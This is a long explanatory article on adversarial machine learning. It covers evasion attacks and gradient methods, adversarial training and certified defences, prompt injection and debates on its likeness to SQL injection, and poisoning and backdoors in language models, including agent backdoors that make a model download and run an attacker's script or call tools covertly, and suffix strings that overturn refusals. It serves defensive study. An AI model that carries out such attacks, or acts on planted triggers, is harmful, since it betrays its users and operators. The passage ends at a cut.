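# Adversarial machine learning and secure model development: the expertise AI security needs and how it relates to traditional cybersecurity

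## What is adversarial machine learning, and how does it differ from other security work?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of its vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory web page, describes machine learning as computers learning from data without being explicitly programmed for a particular task. It says attackers aim to extract information about such a system or to manipulate its inputs to get the outcome they prefer.

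Besides resisting such attacks, defenders must protect the data, code, training runs and files that a model comes from, so that an organisation deploys the model it meant to deploy. This is called secure model development, and much of it resembles ordinary security engineering. Anyone staffing the work therefore needs to know which parts require knowledge of models.

### Models, weights and gradients

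A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the label "stop sign" or an email into a score for how likely it is to be spam. The designers choose the function's general form, but its output for a given input depends on a set of numbers called weights. A simple spam filter could have two weights. It might count how often the words "free" and "invoice" occur in a message, multiply the first count by 0.8 and the second by −0.5, add the results, and put the message in the junk folder if the sum is above 1. An email that contains "free" twice and doesn't contain "invoice" would score 1.6 and go to junk. A large language model, which produces text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, has billions of weights, and people can rarely say what any one of them is for.

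Training finds the weights. The developer collects examples with the right answers attached (for a language model the right answer is simply the next word of the text) and starts from arbitrary weights. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving every weight a small step against its slope therefore makes the loss smaller:

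*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for all the weights, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for its gradient and η for the step size. The training program repeats this step many times. Inference means using the finished model on new inputs, and the weights normally stay fixed during it.

### What security work protects

Security engineers usually classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In January 2020, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute included the US legal definitions of these terms in *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, a response to a draft NIST taxonomy. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

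Several older disciplines serve these goals. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and to detect whether anyone has altered it. Network security controls which machines can reach one another and monitors the traffic between them. Identity and access management establishes who a person or program is and what they may do. Vulnerability management means finding flaws in products, reporting and analysing them, and getting users to fix them or limit the damage.

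All of this applies to AI systems, which run on ordinary computers and networks. *Odyssey* (2021), a paper from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, sorts the consequences of attacks on machine learning into the same few categories as those of attacks on other software. Anything new about attacks on machine learning must therefore be in how they cause the failure.

### Correct code, wrong answer

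*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. A typical vulnerability is a coding mistake. For example, TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for building models, has had buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Someone can find where the programmer left out a check and correct the code to remove the flaw. Spring and colleagues point out that existing practice can handle such flaws, even in machine learning software.

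In the spam filter example, a spammer takes the email that scored 1.6 and adds the word "invoice" twice, which lowers the score to 0.6 and gets the message through. The program counts the words, does the arithmetic and compares the sum with the threshold exactly as its author intended. Training gave "invoice" a negative weight because most of the example emails that mentioned invoices were legitimate.

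Nobody has a complete rule for separating spam from honest mail, as a programmer has for a block of memory (never write past the end), so a filter that misses spam hasn't violated a specification in the same sense. If someone could write such a rule, or one that separates photographs of stop signs from all other photographs, there would be little reason to train a model. Developers instead train the model on examples, which cover a tiny part of the possible inputs. On other inputs, the model does whatever its weights happen to produce, and an attacker can search those inputs for a useful mistake. The gradient can help with the search, because the calculus developers use to work out how to change the weights can also be used to work out how to change the input.

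Conventional security has always had to deal with flaws that involve no faulty code, so this contrast is easy to overstate. Spring and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities of configuration, implementation, protocol and algorithm. If an administrator lets every user write to the directory that holds a Linux machine's basic commands, the machine is vulnerable even though nothing is wrong with its software. MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, turned out to let attackers construct different files with the same fingerprint, even when it is implemented correctly.

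A flaw in a learned model is probably most similar to a broken cryptographic algorithm. But cryptographers could say exactly how MD5 had failed because they could state exactly what it was meant to guarantee. Broken algorithms are also rare. Spring and colleagues say the last one that vulnerability managers had to handle was probably in 2008, so those managers have little practice with them. By contrast, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that NIST published in March 2025, reports that inputs that fool a model occur across many model designs and applications.

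Vassilev and colleagues also note that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, which usually include the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. No comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and researchers have begun to publish results that show limits on what common protections can achieve. Some defences come with guarantees within narrow bounds, but most are used because they appear to work, and a new attack may show that they do not.

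### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues confine their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems. They leave attacks on the underlying platforms to conventional cybersecurity. They treat predictive systems, which classify things or estimate quantities, separately from generative ones, which produce text, images and other content. Within each group, they sort attacks by stage and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

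Attackers can tamper with what a model learns during training or attack the finished model during deployment. Their goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's outputs.

Capability is what the attacker controls, which can be part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at deployment. Some attackers can add examples to the training data but cannot choose their labels, which makes the attack harder. Many can only query the model and see its answers. Attackers of generative systems may also have resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model processes while it runs.

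The main classes of attack then fall into place as follows.

| Attack | Stage | Attacker's goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: changing an input so that a finished model gives the output the attacker wants | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input, or query access |
| Data poisoning: tampering with training data | Training | Integrity or availability; with generative systems also privacy or misuse | Control of some training data |
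| Backdoor poisoning: hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | Training, then deployment | Mostly integrity | Control of some training data and of later inputs |
| Membership inference: working out whether a record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy of the data | Query access |
| Model extraction: copying a model's function or weights through queries | Deployment | Privacy of the model | Query access |
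| Direct prompt injection: a user's own instructions override the operator's | Deployment | Misuse, privacy or integrity | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection: a third party hides instructions in content the model reads | Deployment | Integrity, privacy or availability | Control of a resource |

The spammer who added "invoice" to a message was attempting evasion. Spammers attempt poisoning when they send an email provider many misleading messages in the hope that the provider will train its filter on them. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers tried this on Gmail's spam filter around 2016, using millions of emails.

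Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a hostile entry in a web form reaches a database as a command. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one stream of text, so text in the material can act as an instruction. A web security engineer would recognise the pattern, but the usual remedy for SQL injection, sending the database its commands and data separately, has no straightforward counterpart in a language model.

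The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as any other user, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge is a strong assumption, but they keep it because defenders want to know how a system holds up in the worst case. The assumption is largely realistic for a model whose developer has published the weights.

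Some terms in adversarial machine learning don't match conventional security usage. Researchers in the field say "privacy" where a security engineer would say "confidentiality", and they use it for the theft of a company's model weights as well as the exposure of someone's medical record. They also use "integrity" differently. The statutory definition concerns improper changes to information, but a spammer who writes an email that gets past a filter hasn't changed any of the email provider's information. He has made the filter's classifications less reliable, which the statutory definition covers only with some stretching.

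The SEI researchers had complained about such mismatches in the earlier draft, which NIST (2019) issued as NISTIR 8269 and superseded in 2023 with a draft of the present series. They noted that "poisoning" already had a meaning in network security, where attackers poison the caches used to translate web addresses. Their more serious complaint was that the draft drew on academic papers about classifiers, while a deployed system gives an attacker more to target than the classifier. For example, operators keep benchmark data to check that a model still performs well. An adversary who corrupts that data can make a model that works well appear to be failing, so that its owner wastes money on retraining, or can make a failing model appear to work well. The draft had no label for the second attack. The 2025 edition is broader in at least one way that SEI asked for. It applies the concept of data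 poisoning to every kind of learning, not just classification.

### The hat at the door and the hat in the shop

The SEI comments include the example of a vision model that counts the people in a frame of video, with a logging feature that can save a small picture of each person. One organisation installs the model at a door that opens with a badge and a PIN, as an extra check that nobody slips in behind an authorised colleague. A pharmacy chain installs the same model in its shops to count the customers in line and help plan staffing.

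Suppose the model tends to miss people in winter hats. At the door this is a security problem, because an intruder can put on a hat and follow someone in. In the shop it is a problem of robustness, which is how well the model performs when conditions vary. Missed customers make the count less useful, perhaps more so in cold regions than in warm ones. But anyone may enter the shop, and the chain's security policy there protects the count and the identities of the customers. Wearing a hat in the shop does not violate that policy, even if someone designed the hat specifically to defeat this model.

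The pictures that the logging feature saves at the door help auditors, but those it saves in the shop expose customers. The policy there therefore requires the feature to be off, and an attacker's goal could be to turn it on.

SEI concludes that nobody should call a machine learning system "secure" without qualification. A system can only be secure against a stated attack on a stated resource, and a security policy defines which attacks and resources matter. In the research literature, by contrast, any input that makes a model err often counts as a successful attack. The policy also has to be updated as the system's use changes. If the pharmacy chain began to pay its managers according to the count, it would have good reason to protect the count's accuracy, and the hat would become an attack even though the model had not changed.

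The example also shows that the work needs two kinds of expertise. Someone has to know how vision models fail to find out that hats confuse this one. Deciding whether that matters depends on what the door is for, and security workers have long made judgements of that kind. The decision is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, because the policy has to rule out everything the owner does not want the system to produce, and few owners could write that down in full.

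### Securing AI and using AI for security

"AI security" can also mean using AI to defend computers in general. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), separates these meanings with three labels. "Secure" means protecting AI systems, "Defend" means using AI to improve an organisation's cyber defence, and "Thwart" means building resilience against attackers who use AI. Adversarial machine learning and secure model development belong under "Secure". An analyst who uses a language model to sort through security alerts is working under "Defend" and may know very little about how to attack the model.

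The categories overlap in one place, because security products that rely on machine learning are themselves targets. Using a malware detector to catch malware belongs under "Defend", while protecting the detector from malware authors who try to fool it belongs under "Secure". According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted security tools: a system that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008.

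## How do attackers change a model's behaviour through its inputs?

The spammer who added "invoice" to an email could work by hand, because the filter had only two weights. Attackers of larger models use calculus to find the change. Researchers call the result an adversarial example: an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, to make the model's loss as large as possible. If *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label and δ the alteration, the attacker's problem is

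maximise *L*(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input *i*

The weights *w* stay fixed, and in practice the attacker can stop as soon as the model gives a wrong label.

Researchers try to set the limit ε low enough that the correct answer stays the same. In a digital photograph, each input is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A common limit for small pictures is 8 steps on that scale, a change people often can't see. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. It labelled 94.78% of the test pictures correctly when they were unaltered, but none of them under attack within this limit.

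### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier works like the spam filter, with a weighted sum and a threshold, but has 1,000 inputs. Each weight is either 0.1 or -0.1, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01.

An attacker who knows the weights and wants a lower score lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so 1,000 changes lower it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

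If someone makes changes of the same size but picks their directions at random, some raise the score by 0.001, others lower it by 0.001, and most cancel. The sum of *n* such steps is typically about √*n* times the size of one step, which here is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03.

Testing with random noise therefore misses the attack. If an input scores 0.5 above the threshold, an engineer who adds noise to it will see the score move by about 0.03 and may conclude that changes this small are harmless. Even in a million random trials, the largest move would probably be around 0.15. An attacker can move the score by 1.0, twice what is needed to reach the threshold. Noise is still a sensible test for dirty lenses and faulty sensors, because nobody is aiming those at the threshold. The difference grows with the number of inputs, *n*, because the aligned total rises in proportion to *n* while the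 random total rises in proportion to √*n*. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, the aligned change moves the score nearly 400 times as far as typical random noise of the same size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate on ordinary images. They allowed each pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. The error rate rose to 99%. They also tested random noise as a defence, but neural networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked ones, about the same as a network without that training.

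### From one step to many

A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions between them, so no single list of weights tells the attacker which way to push each input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the local answer. Goodfellow and colleagues used only its signs, in what they called the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*w*, *x*, *y*))

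The attacker changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction raises the model's loss. This takes only one gradient calculation, and for a linear model it produces the largest possible increase in loss within that limit. Changing each pixel by about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave a photograph.

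The slopes of a network change as the input moves, so a single long step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many short steps instead:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*w*, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any input beyond ε back to the limit. The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker uses it to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

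Both methods are now used mainly as parts of larger attacks. Researchers usually test image classifiers with AutoAttack, which, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), combines four attacks. Two of them are refined versions of projected gradient descent.

Researchers have not settled why networks are so easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the nearly linear behaviour that designers build into networks to make them easier to train, which lets small changes add up as they do in the example. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts an assumption of that explanation.

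Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Pictures that people would call a cat vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent ways, depending on the measure, while those that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. Most of the pictures the network labels this way look like noise, and they fill so much of the space of possible pictures that a photograph of a truck is always close to one of them. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions of confidently labelled pictures. This correlation is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it, and even the most robust networks were far from human perception.

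### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker with full access to the weights can compute the gradient using the same software that trained the model. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate it. In the example with 1,000 inputs, an attacker who can see the score could nudge one input at a time and note whether the score rises or falls. That takes 1,001 queries and reveals the sign of every weight. Doing the same for the larger photograph would take more than 150,000 queries for each step, so practical query attacks change many inputs at once and keep the changes that help. If the system returns only a label, without a score, each query reveals less and the attacker needs more of them.

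Some attackers barely need to query the target. They train or download a similar model, attack it with full access and send the resulting inputs to the target. This often works because models that learned the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial images of digits against one network and tried them on another, which misclassified 40.9% of them.

Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives partial protection. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack. It classified 64% of images correctly when the attack was developed on a different network and transferred to it, and 46% when the attacker had its weights.

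### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues trained that network by changing what training tries to minimise. In ordinary training, the developer looks for weights that give a low average loss on the examples. In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has done the worst thing allowed to each example:

minimise over *w* the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of *L*(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

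For a linear model, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. On any input, the attacker can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which in the example is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Training can reduce this shift by shrinking the weights, but the model then makes less use of evidence that helped on ordinary inputs.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the training program approximates it by running an attack on each batch of examples, then updates the weights using the results. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that a network must be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

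In 2017, some researchers believed that secure neural networks were "within reach". *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores them with AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test and limit per pixel value | Most robust model, ordinary accuracy | Same model, accuracy under attack | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy |
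|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The newest of these models dates from 2024. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably from 46%, but an attacker with the weights can still fool the best model on a quarter of the pictures, even though they are tiny and fall into only ten classes. Hardening also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of them, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model.

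Part of that difference arises because the best undefended models use other designs and often more training data, not because of robustness. When Bunzel compared hardened and undefended models of the same or a closely related design, the hardened ones were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Those averages cover all the hardened models, including old ones, and about half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The loss of accuracy would be easy to justify for a camera that guards a door, but much harder to justify for one that counts shoppers.

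Reported accuracy under attack is also an upper limit. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody can try every permitted change, so a picture counts as safe when the known attacks fail on it. A better attack can only lower the score, as has happened to many published defences. A score of 100% is not a realistic target either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which larger models and more data raised robustness on CIFAR-10 but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures fooled people as well.

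### A guarantee within a radius

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer, rather than just evidence that known attacks failed. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing randomised smoothing, a widely known certified defence. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common label.

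This works because a small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old cloud and the new one overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much, whichever direction the attacker chose. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, then no change shorter than

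*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The defender can only estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate comes with a small stated chance of being wrong. Noise failed as a test because it had to stumble on the worst direction, whereas here the proof covers every direction at once.

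The guarantee covers only changes whose length, the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes, is within the radius. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, three times the radius in the example. More noise extends the radius but also hides detail that the classifier needs. Each answer also takes many runs of the model instead of one.

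### Text has no agreed "small" change

All of this depends on a limit on how much the input can change, used as a proxy for whether the right answer stays the same. Mądry and colleagues chose their limit for images because it roughly tracks what people see as the same picture, but they called for more comprehensive measures even for images. Text has no agreed equivalent. Deleting "not" from a contract reverses the meaning by changing a few characters, and a thorough paraphrase can preserve the meaning even when it replaces nearly every word.

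A language model works on tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount such as 0.01. The gradient can suggest promising replacements, but the attacker has to try real tokens to see their effect. Such searches can succeed, and the results can transfer between models. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that near-meaningless strings, added to harmful requests, could overturn the refusals of several models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites evidence that larger language models aren't consistently more robust, although they are usually more accurate.

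In many attacks on language models, the size of the change hardly matters. For example, a job applicant can add an entire hidden paragraph to a CV that a model will screen. A useful threat model for such a system has to state which text the attacker controls, whereas one for an image classifier would state ε, the maximum size of the change.

### Instructions and data in one channel

The hidden paragraph is an indirect prompt injection. It can work because the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material into one sequence of tokens. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in later calculations. A standard model gives a word the same embedding whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in a stranger's CV.

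Developers use special tokens to mark where parts of the input, such as the user's message or a retrieved web page, begin, and they train the model to give some parts more authority than others. But these markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model has to infer each passage's role from context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces successful injections to errors in this inference, where a model treats low-authority text as if it came from someone with authority. The degree of this confusion predicted which injections would succeed.

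In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev and others inserted an unrelated instruction into a prompt, sometimes among the instructions and sometimes in the material to be processed, and compared the outputs. A model that separated instructions from data would obey the inserted instruction only when it appeared among the instructions. None of the nine models they tested did so reliably. Rewording the prompts and further training didn't produce a model that both separated them reliably and remained useful.

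In a follow-up, *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself. They applied a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all tokens that the application had labelled as data, so that the same word has a different embedding in a CV than in an instruction. They then trained six fairly small models to follow instructions in the ordinary way, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points with little loss of usefulness. On standard tests of indirect injection, the attacks' average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% in the best case and from 45% to 36% in the worst. This is good evidence that the architecture matters, but a 36% success rate is still far from secure, and the tests used stock attacks that weren't designed to defeat the rotation.

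### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Whether people see prompt injection as an old flaw or a new one affects which remedies they choose. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, argues that it is new. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote the piece and considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous.

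David C starts his argument with parameterised queries, which fixed SQL injection by keeping a visitor's entry separate from the command. The database engine never runs that entry as a command, whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions to enforce. Detecting attacks, training the model to favour its instructions and marking the data are all attempts to add this distinction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

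He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In conventional security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into misusing its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only reduce the likelihood and harm of confusion in a language model, mainly by restricting what it may do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable.

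The following month, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cited the NCSC and agreed that the analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads, but mostly for a different reason. It gives both attacks the same root cause, a lack of separation between instructions and input, and stresses the difference in the damage they can do. SQL injection usually stays within a database, while prompt injection can reach everything the application has permission to use.

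Others group prompt injection with older injection attacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls it a modern form of classical injection, while noting that it works through the meaning of text and older web attacks through syntax. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace its lineage back through SQL injection to buffer overflows. They conclude that enforcing a structure cured these earlier flaws, whereas recognising malicious input never did. They accept that natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so they want the structure enforced outside the model. In practice this is very close to David C's position, and the disagreement is largely about terminology.

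The more important disagreement is whether a future model could enforce the separation internally. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible when instructions and data share one embedding space and nothing enforces a separation. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't rule out architectures that do enforce one. ASIDE is a step towards such an architecture, though its results fall far short of what parameterised queries achieved.

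*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack, because hostile data can mislead an agent that obeys no hostile instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the account number. The agent follows only the user's instruction but sends the money to the fraudster.

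Tests can also make a defence look better than it is. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes a model that processes an injected sentence as data from one that skips it. Most tests count both as successes, but a translation model that skips every sentence resembling a command translates badly. Like the hardened image classifiers, it resists attacks but does ordinary tasks less well.

### The knowledge this work demands

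David C has noticed that many colleagues with web security experience mistake prompt injection for SQL injection. They are right to distrust outside text, but that doesn't mean they know what a language model does with it. To judge a design like ASIDE, someone has to know what an embedding is, where the rotation happens in the calculation, and why later layers might still mix the two kinds of token.

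Testing a classifier requires practice in optimisation and some statistics. The tester chooses the attack's loss, step length and starting points. If these are badly chosen, the attack can get stuck and give a vulnerable model the same high score as a robust one. An accuracy of 75% under attack, measured on 1,000 pictures, also has a margin of error from sampling of nearly three percentage points either way. Testing more pictures reduces that margin but does not correct for an attack that was too weak.

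## How can training data be corrupted, and how can a model be copied or made to leak?

Attackers who poison the training data change a model's weights, unlike those who use evasion or prompt injection. Other attackers extract information about the training data or copy the model, without changing it.

### Damaging a model and steering it

The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained fairly small language models on text with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They measured perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 predicts text about as well as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

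Δ ≈ *C* · *s*ᵃ

Here *s* is the corrupted share of the tokens, while *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of its training. Because the damage depends on the share, an attacker would need an enormous amount of corrupted text to spoil a model trained on trillions of tokens. The developer would also probably notice, since the model would do badly on ordinary tests.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on one subject or task without affecting the rest. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested this on 12 language models by planting a chosen name, year or other detail in training examples for particular tasks. The models reproduced a fixed detail 26.0% of the time on average when each poisoned example mentioned it once, and 57.7% when each mentioned it five times. In a closer test on one task, the poisoning had almost no effect on other tasks.

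A backdoor is narrower still. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can test the model thoroughly and see nothing wrong.

### How a trigger takes hold

Suppose an email provider trains its spam filter on messages that users have labelled, and a spammer wants the filter to let through any message containing the word "zephyr". He sends spam containing "free" and "zephyr" to accounts he controls and marks it as legitimate.

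In a filter that uses a weighted sum, the slope of the loss for a word's weight is proportional to how often the word occurs in the message. Ordinary messages don't contain "zephyr", so the slope is zero and its weight stays at 0. Each poisoned message lowers the weight. If each one lowers it by 0.01, 100 messages bring it to -1, and an email containing "zephyr" that used to score 1.6 now scores 0.6 and reaches the inbox. The poisoned messages also lower the weight for "free", but genuine spam raises it again, so the filter still catches spam that lacks the trigger.

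Ten million clean messages would protect the provider no better than ten thousand in this example, because none of them changes the weight for "zephyr". In a neural network, the same weights serve many words, so training on clean data can alter what the model learned from the poisoned examples. But the example suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the training data.

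### The number of poisoned documents

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should behave. Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the percentage of the text that the attacker controls, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, and that number rises as larger models train on more text.

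Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random places. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

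Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, three for each combination. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. After the trigger, the perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200; a rise of 50 already means noticeably degraded text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

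The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked.

However, it is easy to teach a model to write gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not give their pretrained models the safety training that commercial models receive. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably argues that the result makes training-data poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

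Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but it gives less support to the specific figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, using a backdoor meant to make an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set. With about 1,000 or more, it often took hold, and the share again explained little.

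Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to teach models a more dangerous behaviour, which was to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands into a computer. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might type without any help from the attacker. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with such a path. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in material attached to the task, it did so on 10.5% of prompts.

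But those results required poisoning 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues ran that test once. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on what the model is meant to learn, and nobody has shown how that number grows for complicated behaviour.

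It is also unclear how model size affects poisoning. The file-path backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest agent and 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and found that fine-tuning undid more of the bias in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The results may both be right, because the Citroën type of poison had no trigger and was meant to shift an opinion. A developer can't infer much from either result about a model a hundred times larger.

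### Getting poison into the data

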